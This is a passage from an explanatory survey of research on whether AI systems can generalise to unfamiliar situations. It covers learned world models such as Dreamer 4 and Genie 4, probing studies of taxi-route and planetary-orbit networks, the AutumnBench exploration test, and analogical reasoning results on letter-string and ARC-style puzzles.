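| Reward is the smaller score | Weighs new conflicts well | Improves on practised conflicts only |

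For the first two copies, "first" and "second" must have meanings that carry over to new conflicts. For example, in every conflict the researchers could set an explicit task against the interests of someone it leaves out, then reward one copy for favouring the task and the other for favouring that person.

Each new conflict should come in three versions: the original, one with a change that should alter the decision (the patient is in hospital), and one with a change that shouldn't (the front door is a different colour). A model would pass only if it got all three right, because a fixed rule can get the first and third right, and a model that reacts to every change can get the first and second right. Researchers should also give the test to a sample of adults and drop any case on which people can't agree, since nobody could say what the right balance was.

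Outside researchers could run the experiment on a model with public weights, though they would need to confirm that the practice conflicts hadn't overlapped with its earlier training. They should also vary the number of goals. If the third copy did as well as people on conflicts between two goals but fell far behind on conflicts between six, both explanations would be partly right. Better rewards would have corrected the bias, but they alone would not have removed a limit on handling more goals.

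## Imagining the results of actions

The night desk can weigh a patient's treatment against the wiring only if it can predict how each option would affect both. A world model makes these predictions, but researchers use the term for several things. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists models that predict how a situation changes, video generators, learned simulators, and models that predict observations and actions together. Under a loose definition, even a policy, the part of an agent that chooses its actions, contains an implicit world model.

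Success at generating realistic video, predicting the results of actions or choosing the right action is weak evidence of success at the others. A video generator could produce a convincing video of a flood in which closing the wrong valve stops the water, and an agent could choose the right valve out of habit without predicting what closing it would do.

### Practising in an imagined game

The Dreamer series of game-playing agents is a good example of networks that learn from imagined actions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which learned to play Minecraft from 2,541 hours of recorded human play. Minecraft players gather materials, make tools and dig for minerals in a large 3D world. Dreamer 4 could not act in the game itself before its test.

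Training starts by compressing the video. One network turns each frame into a much shorter list of numbers, z, and another rebuilds the frame from that list. (LeCun's JEPA skips the rebuilding.) The training program hides up to 90% of a frame at random, so the networks have to learn what the missing parts probably look like.

Next, a larger network learns to predict z for the next frame from earlier frames and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. The program mixes the true z with random noise, and the network has to recover the clean version. In simplified form,

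noisy z = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × true z

error = (0.9τ + 0.1) × ‖predicted z − true z‖².

Here τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (no noise), and the double bars denote the distance between two lists of numbers. Very noisy examples get less weight because the network can do little better on them than predict an average frame. To imagine a new frame, the network starts from noise and cleans it up in four passes.

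The same network then learns to predict what the human player did next, which gives Dreamer 4 a policy that copies people. It also learns to predict whether the player earned a reward on one of 20 tasks.

Only then does the imagined practice begin. Starting from a recorded moment, the policy picks an action, the world model predicts the next z, and the policy picks another action based on that prediction. Except at the end of a game, the program scores each imagined step with

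Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

where r is the predicted reward, v is a learned estimate of future rewards, and γ is 0.997. λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the score relies on the imagined sequence rather than on the estimate. Suppose there is no reward yet, v is 0.2 and the next step's R is 0.8. With λ at 0.5 and γ rounded to 1, R is 0.5. That is better than the estimate of 0.2, so training makes the action more likely. If R had been below 0.2, training would have made the action less likely.

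The program also penalises the policy for moving too far from the human play it copied. This helps keep the policy in situations where the world model has data, but it discourages very unusual solutions.

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 hour-long games, each in a new, randomly generated world. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found a diamond in 0.7%. No earlier agent that learned only from recordings had found one. An agent built on Gemma 3, a Google model trained on images and text, learned by copying people, without imagined practice, and made an iron pickaxe in 11% of games.

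An experienced player needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions, to find a diamond. Dreamer 4 doesn't imagine that far ahead. With the discount factor γ at 0.997, a reward 1,000 actions away (50 seconds of play) counts for only 5% of its value. In the test, the researchers supplied the long-range plan as a fixed sequence of tasks leading to the diamond. Imagined practice improved the agent's skill at each task.

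Dreamer 4 also does all its imagining during training. When it plays, its policy reacts directly to the screen. LeCun's design would imagine the results of its options when choosing between them, which is what fixing an unfamiliar leak requires.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview since updated to cover Dreamer 4, compares this recipe with the training of language models, which also learn from a large and varied record of human behaviour and then practise on sequences they generate themselves. In a language model, however, a single network both chooses the actions and predicts what follows. Supporters of the extension view could reasonably count Dreamer 4 as evidence for their general approach, though it is not a language model.

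### Why long predictions go wrong

Errors accumulate over imagined steps as they do over a long task. If the night desk sends a robot on a 50-step route to the basement valves, and its world model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.98, independently of the others, the chance that all 50 predictions are right is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The calculation counts every mistake as equally serious, so it overstates the effect of minor ones, such as getting the colour of a door wrong. But it leaves out how mistakes spread. Each predicted frame becomes part of the input for the next, so an error about the robot's position can affect all later predictions.

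Hafner and colleagues reduced this build-up partly by adding slight noise to earlier frames during generation, which makes the model less sensitive to its own imperfections. They also measured the training error on the clean frame, as in the formula above, which cut a standard measure of video error from 326 to 151. But the model's context covers only 9.6 seconds, so an object may change if a player looks away from it for longer than that.

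A world model can also predict what usually happens instead of what a particular action would cause. When people placed a few blocks in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft world model, it soon added large structures that nobody had built. They completed 5 of 16 test tasks in Oasis and 14 in Dreamer 4's world model.

Replanning after each step, as in LeCun's design, limits how much prediction errors build up. If the robot imagines only five steps at a time, all five predictions behind each plan are right about 90% of the time. Over 50 steps, the robot will still get about one next-step prediction wrong on average, but its next observation will correct the error before it affects later predictions.

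This doesn't help if the first step can't be undone, such as cutting off the water during dialysis. It can also miss a consequence that comes after the fifth step, unless the system has a good estimate of what happens after that.

A wrong rule is harder to correct. If the world model has learned that closing one valve always stops a leak, every new plan will repeat the mistake, even if it starts from the correct current state. To avoid this, the system has to update the model as it plans. After each action, it can compare the predicted z with the observed one, adjust the weights to reduce the difference, and plan again. One surprising result could then improve the prediction for every valve on the same loop. But a single observation may have several explanations, and a system that adjusts its weights too strongly could learn that valves never work. In-context learning could also correct the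 rule, if the model gives the new observation more weight than what it learned before.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Dreamer 4's designers built a world model into it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, any agent that can reach a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a world model, whatever its design.

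Their proof recovers the agent's predictions from its choices. Suppose a stiff valve closes on only some attempts, and the agent has to choose between two goals: closing it at most k times in 10 attempts, or more than k times. If the agent chooses the second goal when k is 6 or less and the first when k is 7 or more, it behaves as if the valve closes about two times in three. Using more than 10 attempts gives a finer estimate.

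In general, let P be the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))],

where n is the greatest number of subgoals the agent can handle in sequence. δ is its maximum failure rate, measured against the best possible agent. If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.24 when n is 11, but no larger than 0.07 when n is 101. An agent that can pursue longer sequences of goals must therefore have a more accurate model. One that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need a model at all, as Richens and colleagues prove separately.

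The theorem assumes a finite number of states, rules that never change, and an agent that can see everything relevant. It also assumes that any state can be reached from any other. A block of flats does not meet most of these conditions, since the pipes are behind walls and some harm is permanent. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

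Real agents also fail completely at some goals, which makes the guarantee worthless for them. Richens and colleagues tested this case with agents in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. A simplified version of their method still recovered the environment's rules with low average error, as long as the agents did well on average at long sequences of goals.

The proof covers new goals in a familiar environment, but the caretaker is in an unfamiliar building, so the main question about novel situations remains open. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge. Suppose a pressure gauge always drops just as a damp patch appears. An agent could reach every goal in that building by learning that the two go together. In a building with a broken gauge, it would also have to know that the leak makes the gauge drop, not the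 reverse.

The theorem's guarantee is also weak for rare events. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the same formula with n = 101 and δ = 0.1 allows an error of almost 0.005, so an agent could satisfy the theorem while treating the outcome as impossible. The theorem also establishes only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan.

Richens and colleagues think the result removes a major reason for avoiding explicit world models, since a general agent has to learn one anyway. That supports LeCun's case for building one in, but also the extension view. If language models can already pursue many long sequences of goals, they may have learned world models without anyone designing them. To find out, researchers need to test what trained networks have learned.

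### Taxi routes and planetary orbits

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, and the network learned to predict the next turn. They trained some networks on shortest routes and others on routes that wandered at random. All the networks used the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and had between 89 million and 1.5 billion weights.

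The networks did very well by ordinary measures. Almost every turn they predicted was legal, and the network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. The researchers then checked whether a network allowed the same next turns after two different routes to the same intersection, with the same destination. They also forced the taxi off course by replacing some of the network's turns with the legal turn it rated lowest.

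| Training routes | Consistency score for two routes to one place (1 is perfect) | Valid trips, no detours | Valid trips, 10% of turns replaced | Valid trips, 75% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 99% | 6% | 0% |
| Random wandering | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 51% |

The street map that the researchers reconstructed from the wandering network's routes included impossible streets and nonexistent flyovers. They concluded that even this network was far from recovering the true map. They found a similar pattern in language models of the time. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle about seating three people, but scored only 0.21 for consistency when different clues left the same arrangements possible.

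A September 2026 reanalysis, *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas), challenges the conclusion about the wandering network. The researchers found an accurate map in the network's internal activity, from which they could identify the taxi's current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. Further tests showed that the network used this map to choose turns. In 200 cases, they edited the network's internal position to place the taxi at a different intersection, and the network chose the correct turn from there 93% of the time. With edits based on random intersections, that fell to 8%.

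The network's errors came mostly from losing its place. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and when the signal for the current one weakens, the signal for another can replace it. This happened mainly when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 from its destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the correct position, success with detours rose from 63% to 72%, so losing its place explains some but not all of the problem.

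The original criticism holds up better for the network trained on shortest paths, in which Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections that reliably. Size doesn't explain the difference, because a network as large as the one trained on wandering routes, but trained on slightly varied shortest paths, reached only 17.1%. The wandering routes included many more ways of reaching and leaving each place. The caretaker might similarly learn more about the pipes by trying valves than by watching a plumber take the quickest route to every repair.

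In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) instead changed the training so that the network also had to predict its own next internal state. This resembles LeCun's idea of predicting summaries. In tests by Beckmann and colleagues, the new training improved the network's map, raising the share of streets they could recover from 82% to 95%, but success with detours rose only from 77.5% to 78.5%.

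Vafa's second study is harder to explain as a network losing its place. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for a formula that described its answers. Newton's law is

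F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't mention distance at all. Each of the five samples produced a different formula, and none was Newton's. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law every time.

The comparison model had an advantage because the orbits gave the network little information about a planet's own mass, which cancels out of the planet's motion around a much heavier sun. But the orbits did contain plenty of information about distance, so a network that had learned how gravity works should at least have found that the force falls with the square of the distance.

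Predicting orbits doesn't require Newton's laws, since Kepler did it without them. The network also had nothing to act on and no goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The study is good evidence that accurate prediction can rely on shortcuts that don't transfer to a new task, but much weaker evidence about a system that has trained on many tasks and can experiment.

### Finding out how an unfamiliar world works

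In *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave language models that chance to experiment. Their test, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds with unfamiliar rules, some based on plant growth or simple games. A player explores a world for as long as it likes, without being scored, and can press a button to reset everything. It then gets one of three kinds of task: filling in a hidden part of a scene, spotting when a rule changes, or reaching a target arrangement.

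The researchers tested 517 people and five models from 2025: Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and a version of Qwen3. People outscored all the models in every world and on every kind of task. Giving the models more computing power improved their scores in 25 of the worlds but not in the other 18.

For each of the 129 tasks, Warrier and colleagues set the human score at the 80th percentile of 20 people's attempts, because many participants made little effort. Each model had a single attempt. The models also received each scene as a table of colour names, while people saw it on a screen. These choices probably widened the gap between people and models, but changing the models' instructions never came close to eliminating it.

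How the players explored may be more informative than their scores. Resetting and waiting to see what happened each made up about 12.5% of the different actions people tried, but together they made up less than 7% for every model. Claude never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. After a reset, people tended to repeat much of what they had just done, as someone would when changing one thing at a time to find a cause.

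Models also had trouble dropping a rule. Some detected that a test scene contradicted what they had learned earlier but still answered by the old rule. A night desk that did the same could close one valve, report that the water was still flowing, and keep planning as if the pipes had a single supply.

Warrier and colleagues note that the link between resets and better scores doesn't prove that resetting caused the improvement. The models they tested are also more than a year old. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, which also uses unfamiliar games, have risen steeply, so the gap on AutumnBench may no longer be as large.

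### Convincing scenes and correct predictions

Google DeepMind's Genie 4, announced on 27 October 2026, generates a scene with sound that a person can explore and change by typing instructions. The company called simulating the world "a crucial aspect of building AGI", according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*.

Genie 4 can also work with a language model that plans. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash watches the imagined scene, breaks a task into steps, checks whether each step has succeeded and adjusts the plan if something changes. Mynavi News' *Google、ワールドモデル「Genie 4」提供開始 探索中の編集や環境音・会話の生成に対応* (2026) describes a demonstration in which another Gemini model sent written steps to Genie 4, which simulated a humanoid robot playing checkers.

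These scenes are still short. The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, while Mynavi News, citing the official model page, reports about one minute of continuous control. Objects can change position or appearance after long exploration or complicated edits, and complex physical interactions remain a research problem.

Genie 4 does show that a network can generate a varied, responsive scene in real time, which would have been useful for the night desk's training, but this doesn't establish that its predictions are correct. If a user types that the rain should stop and it stops, the model has followed an instruction rather than predicted the weather. The planning set-up has a similar weakness, because Gemini judges each step from Genie 4's own video. If Genie 4 wrongly shows that closing one valve stops the leak, Gemini will mark the step as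 a success. Only a comparison with real pipes, or with a simulator known to be accurate, would reveal the mistake.

### Leaving one mechanism out of training

Hafner and colleagues ran a partial test of whether a model can imagine the results of actions beyond its training. They trained a world model on video from Minecraft's main region and from two regions that look very different, the Nether and the End, but gave it the players' actions only for the main region. Having the actions for all three regions makes a model's predicted pictures more accurate, and this model achieved 76% to 80% of that improvement in the Nether and the End. What it had learned about the effects of actions therefore carried over to regions where it had been given no examples of actions.

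Its training did include video of these places, though. In an earlier experiment, a model trained without any video of the Nether did poorly there. Many actions, such as walking and digging, also work much the same way in all three regions.

A stronger test would leave a mechanism out of the training data. Researchers could train a network from scratch on simulated buildings, so that they knew everything in its data. The data would include loops of pipe with water arriving from both sides, and valves that stop the flow in pipes with a single supply, but never a closed valve on a loop. The network would then have to predict, before acting, whether closing one valve would stop the leak in each of 20 new buildings, half of them with loops. A network that always predicted that one valve would be enough would get 10 right. Random guessing would get 18 or more right only about once in 5,000 attempts,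 so a score that high would be strong evidence that the network had worked out the result from what it had learned about loops and valves.

The researchers should then ask for predictions about sequences of several valves and check whether accuracy falls faster for layouts with loops than for familiar buildings. They could also edit the network's internal record of the layout, as Beckmann and colleagues did with the taxi's position. If the network then chose a different valve to suit the edited layout, it would be using its prediction to decide what to do.

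To test the leading language models this way, researchers would have to invent new, private rules each time and record the model's prediction before each action. A model that gave the right answer only after trying the valves would have learned quickly, but too late if the first valve it tried had cut off the dialysis.

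## Reasoning by analogy to unfamiliar cases

To compare the flats with her old school, the caretaker had to match the heating pipes to the water pipes and carry over one relation: if water can arrive from two sides, closing one side doesn't stop it.

The relations that matter most are often causal. Psychologists use sets of stories to test whether people notice these relations. In one story, a mule suspects that some pears are rotten and wants to check, but he can't reach them and is disappointed. In a good match, a girl suspects that some records are bad and wants to buy them to find out, but she can't afford them and is disappointed. In a poor match, the girl wants the records, can't afford them, and then decides they are probably boring. The events are nearly the same, but now the disappointment causes her low opinion of the records.

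### The same puzzle in two alphabets

Much of the evidence on language models comes from letter-string puzzles, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed for studying analogy. The solver sees one string of letters change and has to change another in the same way. The table shows one puzzle in the ordinary alphabet and again in a reordered alphabet, which the solver can see throughout.

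The first nine letters of the reordered alphabet are x y l k w b f z t. The next nine are n j r q a h v g m, and the remaining eight don't matter here.

| | Ordinary alphabet | Reordered alphabet |
|---|---|---|
| Example | a b c d → a b c f | q a h v → q a h m |
| Positions of the letters | 1 2 3 4 → 1 2 3 6 | 13 14 15 16 → 13 14 15 18 |
| String to change | i j k l (9 10 11 12) | k w b f (4 5 6 7) |
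| Answer | i j k n (9 10 11 14) | k w b t (4 5 6 9) |

In both versions, the last letter moves forward two places and the others stay the same. "Replace the last letter with f" also fits the first example, but people generally agree on how to answer such puzzles. A solver that has worked out the relation only has to look up the new order, while one that relies on having seen "l m n" thousands of times may get the first version right and the second wrong.

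### How the dispute began

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, with 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, on letter-string puzzles in the ordinary alphabet. GPT-3 scored higher than the average student and had trouble with the same kinds of puzzle (correlation 0.7). It also beat the average of 40 students on digit matrices, which are three-by-three grids of numbers with one cell missing. Webb and colleagues had invented these for the study, so GPT-3 couldn't have seen them in training. The students did clearly better at matching stories like the one about the mule.

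Webb and colleagues concluded that the ability to reason by analogy had emerged from training on text, without any practice on such puzzles. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) later repeated the digit matrix experiment with a different model, Mixtral-8x7B, and confirmed the main effects.

One objection is that models may do well on these puzzles because the normal alphabet is so common in their training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, argued that the study's methods could not establish a general ability, and found that GPT-3 and GPT-4 did worse with a reordered alphabet. Researchers call puzzles like this counterfactual tasks, a term from Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?* They need the same method as a familiar task but change something that people normally take for granted. In base 9, for example, 7 + 5 is written 13, because the first digit counts nines.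 Someone who understands carrying can work this out, but someone who has only memorised ordinary sums will answer 12.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024) ran the largest test of this kind in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They reordered 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and gave the letter puzzles to 263 people and three OpenAI models. They complicated some puzzles further, such as by doubling every letter or reversing the string. They also changed the digit matrices by moving the empty cell from its usual place at the bottom right or replacing the digits with symbols.

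| Puzzle | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Letter strings, no complications (all alphabets) | 75.4% | 45.2% |
| Letter strings, one complication (all alphabets) | 35.8% | 27.1% |
| Letter strings, three complications (no symbols) | 26.0% | 19.5% |
| Digit matrices, original form | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, empty cell moved | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols for digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |

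On the simplest letter strings, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while the models' scores dropped sharply when the alphabet changed. With three complications, both people and models did poorly in every alphabet, so people's advantage was largest on easy analogies.

Another weakness was that GPT-4's choice between stories depended on their order. In the original study's data, it picked the right story 16 times out of 18 when that story came first, but only 11 times out of 18 when it came second. In Lewis and Mitchell's own test, the order affected GPT-4 but not people.

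### Counting letters with code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models' real difficulty was counting. To solve the second puzzle in the table, a model must identify that m comes two places after v. When they asked GPT-4 how far apart two letters were in the reordered alphabet, it was right only 10.8% of the time, even though the second letter was never more than two places before or after the first.

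Without code, GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the reordered puzzles. A version that could write and run code did about as well as the 196 people tested, but solved 22.5% when told not to use code. Letting the model write out its reasoning helped a little, but much less than code did.

GPT-4 used code for this without being told to. A preprint of the reply by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) reproduces its answer to the puzzle in the table. GPT-4 wrote a short program to find each letter's position, found that the last one had gone up by two, and wrote another program to make the same change to k w b f. A second, newly invented alphabet gave almost the same results, so the model is unlikely to have seen the answers before. On one kind of puzzle with steps of two, GPT-4 usually didn't run code to measure the step, but used a step of one and got nine out of ten wrong.

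Some of GPT-4's mistakes came from applying a reasonable but unintended rule. Suppose x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters by the reordered alphabet, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives h a q r j. Valid alternatives like this accounted for 38% of GPT-4's errors with code, compared with 39% of people's errors in earlier research.

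The reply is convincing about reordered alphabets because GPT-4 had to work out that positions mattered and what the change was, while the code found the positions and applied the change. This approach converts an unfamiliar puzzle into a familiar one about numbers, but Webb and colleagues point out that people also solve problems by restating them in a more familiar form.

Difficulty with counting can't explain all the earlier failures, though. The models that Lewis and Mitchell tested could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which is all that some of the simplest puzzles require. Moving the empty cell in a digit matrix doesn't make the counting harder, yet it lowered GPT-4's score by 33 percentage points. GPT-4 may have been better at continuing a pattern from the end than at filling a gap in the middle.

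*Emergent symbolic mechanisms support abstract reasoning* (2025) also offers some evidence of how a network could handle relations without code. It identifies three groups of components in language models that work in sequence. The first turns words into abstract variables according to how they relate to each other, the second continues the pattern of variables, and the third finds the word that belongs to the predicted variable. Given "pen cup pen" and then "key jar", for instance, a network could represent the pattern as A B A, predict another A and answer "key". This fits the earlier objection to Marcus that training might produce something like a variable without engineers adding one.

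### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

Models newer than GPT-3 and GPT-4 have been tested on a harder kind of supplied analogy, Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. The rules use ideas that Chollet considers close to innate in people, such as objects, small numbers and simple geometry.

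The best entry in the 2024 ARC-AGI-1 competition used a language model that trained further during the test. It scored about 54%, well short of the 85% needed for a $600,000 prize. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 then scored 76% even on a low-effort setting, and scores have since risen to the 97.5% mentioned earlier. People averaged 64% on a somewhat easier public set. These results come from different sets of puzzles, so small gaps between scores mean little, but the overall rise is far too large to be explained by differences in the puzzles.

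ARC-AGI-2 uses the same format but is designed to be much harder. In early, partial testing, o3's cheaper setting scored about 4% on it. This was a useful warning at the time, because a system with a general skill at finding rules should not drop from 76% to 4% when the rules become more complicated. The result is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, which are several generations newer.

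### Right answers from unintended rules

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reported scores of 25% for GPT-4 and 91% for people on ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles about 16 concepts, such as inside and outside. But a correct grid doesn't show which rule produced it. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) therefore asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule for each ConceptARC puzzle as well as draw the new grid. They judged whether each rule was the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong.

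In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by the number that stood for their colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver had to pick the colour in the middle. Claude looked for the least common colours and took the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to be right.

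| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% (first attempt) | about 7% |

An unintended rule can fail when an irrelevant detail changes. If someone renumbered the colours, Claude's rule might pick a different colour, while "take the one in the middle" would still work. The night desk could make a similar mistake if, in every building it had records for, the valve with the higher serial number happened to supply the upper floors.

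The comparison with people is weaker than it appears in the table. About 19% of the rules behind people's correct grids were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended, people's share of unintended rules would rise to about 26%, almost the same as o3's. People also saw coloured pictures, while the models saw grids of numbers, so only the models could be misled by the numbers. Nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts with the numerical version.

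The models were much less accurate when they saw the puzzles as pictures. Without code, o3 got only 5.6% of the grids right. With code, it got 29.2% right but stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule without producing the correct grid. Beger and colleagues therefore think that accuracy overestimates models' grasp of abstract rules when the puzzles are in text and underestimates it when they are in pictures.

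The stated rules seem to reflect reasonably well how the models got their answers, since the grid matched the rule in over 90% of the cases the researchers checked. But the choice of rule was unstable: when the researchers ran a sample of puzzles three times, the rule fell into the same category every time in only about 55% of cases.

### Ten tests of one rule

Testing the same rule repeatedly can also reveal a shortcut. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, each with three examples and ten test grids. The best model they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the test grids right. It solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

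If the model had either understood a puzzle completely or not at all, those last two figures would be the same. If it had instead had an independent 63% chance on every grid, it would have solved all ten only about 1% of the time:

0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01.

The result lies between these extremes, as the model apparently had a reliable rule for some puzzles and only part of one for many others. Some failures may be slips in applying the right rule, because one wrong cell makes the whole grid wrong. Between them, the models solved all ten tests for 69% of the puzzles, so most of the puzzles were solvable.

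Mondorf and colleagues deliberately tested only models with public weights, so the results don't show how the strongest commercial models would do. They also didn't test people on the new puzzles.

A network with 18 million weights, trained from scratch on the puzzles, got 18% of the test grids right after three examples of each puzzle and 77% right after 24. With 24 examples, it solved all ten tests for 58% of the puzzles. Three examples usually leave several possible rules, and people choose among them partly by expecting the rule to be about whole objects. The small network lacked this bias and needed more examples to rule out the alternatives.

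Inside Qwen3.5-27B, puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to have more similar representations than puzzles about the same concept, such as inside and outside. At the layer where the pattern was clearest, a puzzle was closer to one with the same operation than to one with a different operation 73% of the time. The figure for concepts was 65%, and chance would be 50%. Researchers haven't established that the model uses this organisation to solve puzzles. If it does, it might connect two cases that call for the same action more easily than two with the same underlying layout, such as a loop of pipes.

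Fairly clear evidence now shows that language models can carry relations from a supplied analogy over to material they are very unlikely to have memorised, especially when code does the counting. The strongest remaining doubts are about whether they choose the intended relation and apply it every time.

### Finding the right case to compare

The caretaker's task was harder than any of these puzzles because nobody showed her the school and told her to compare it with the flats. Nagy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogy making as amortised model construction*, explain why such a comparison could matter so much. In their example, a parent tells a child with her first email account that the password is like a key. The child can then match "locked" with "logged out", and fetching the key with remembering the password. She knows at once that a similar-looking password won't work and that she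 shouldn't let anyone steal hers.

They treat each situation as a set of states and actions, with rules for what each action leads to. In simplified form, the analogy holds if

f(next(s, a)) = next′(f(s), g(a)).

Here s is a state of the door and a is an action. f and g translate states and actions into their email equivalents, next gives the result of acting on the door, and next′ gives the result of acting on the account. The child gets "logged in" whether she unlocks the door and then translates the result, or translates first and then enters the password. The equation only has to hold for the relevant parts, so it doesn't matter that a password isn't turned like a key.

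By naming the key, the parent saves the child most of the work. Nagy and colleagues point out that people have limited time and energy for thinking, and must use it both to build a model of a situation and to solve the problem within that model:

cost of building the model + cost of solving it ≤ what the person can afford.

An analogy reduces both burdens because it reuses earlier thinking. Without the parent, though, the child would have to search her own memory for a useful comparison. If she remembered 1,000 situations and could describe each in five ways, she would have 5,000 possible comparisons before she considered different ways of describing the email account.

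How the caretaker describes the new situation also affects which memories seem relevant. She may remember a blown fuse if she thinks of the flood as an electrical danger, but she is more likely to remember the school if she thinks of it as water with two ways in. She also has to notice when a comparison fails. Nagy and colleagues give the example of a chair on a pedestal in a museum, which looks like something to sit on but isn't.

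The paper is a theoretical sketch without experiments. It explains why finding an analogy is hard for someone who has to search through cases one at a time, but a language model may not search that way. Its training has combined an enormous number of cases in the same weights, and it could draw on several at once when responding to a prompt. That might make finding an analogy easier for a model than for a person, or it might lead the model to favour cases that merely use similar words.

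Webb and colleagues included a small test of this in their first study. In the problem, a doctor wants to destroy a tumour with radiation, but one ray strong enough to do it would also harm healthy tissue. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. People rarely think of this unaided, but they do better after reading about a general who captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads.

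GPT-3 did not solve the problem on its own, but it did after receiving the story about the general. When the researchers added two irrelevant stories, it missed the connection and returned to its first answer. Once they told it to consider the earlier stories, it identified the general's story as the relevant one and solved the problem. People show the same pattern of missing the analogy until they get a hint.

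This was an informal test of one old model. The tumour problem dates from 1945, so current models may well know the answer, which makes it a poor test of whether they can find an analogy themselves. ARC-AGI puzzles test part of this ability, because the solver has to decide whether to think in terms of objects, colours or numbers. But each puzzle comes with its own examples, so the solver never has to work out which past case is relevant.

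### Taking away the hint

A better test would use newly invented cases. Researchers could write 40 short reports about imaginary machines that each work in an unusual way, and give them to a model and a group of people. After some unrelated work, both would get a problem that looks completely different, such as one about hospital queues, but has the same underlying structure as one of the machines. Both would keep access to the reports throughout, so that forgetting didn't affect the result.

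The researchers would compare four versions:

| Version | What the solver gets |
|---|---|
| Baseline | The problem, with the relevant report removed |
| No hint | The problem and all 40 reports |
| General reminder | The same, plus advice to look for a case with a similar structure |
| Named case | The same, plus the title of the relevant report |

The share of the possible benefit that a solver gets without help is

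(no hint − baseline) / (named case − baseline).

If a model solves 10% of the problems at baseline, 30% with no hint and 90% with the case named, it gains 20 points without a hint and 80 with the case named, so its share is 20/80, or 25%. A model could be excellent at using analogies it is given and still have a low share. Its share should be compared with people's, which may also be low.

Some problems should include a decoy report, such as one about a real hospital queue that works differently. Otherwise a model could do well by using whichever report sounded most similar. Researchers should also include problems that none of the reports can help with, to check whether the model forces an analogy anyway.

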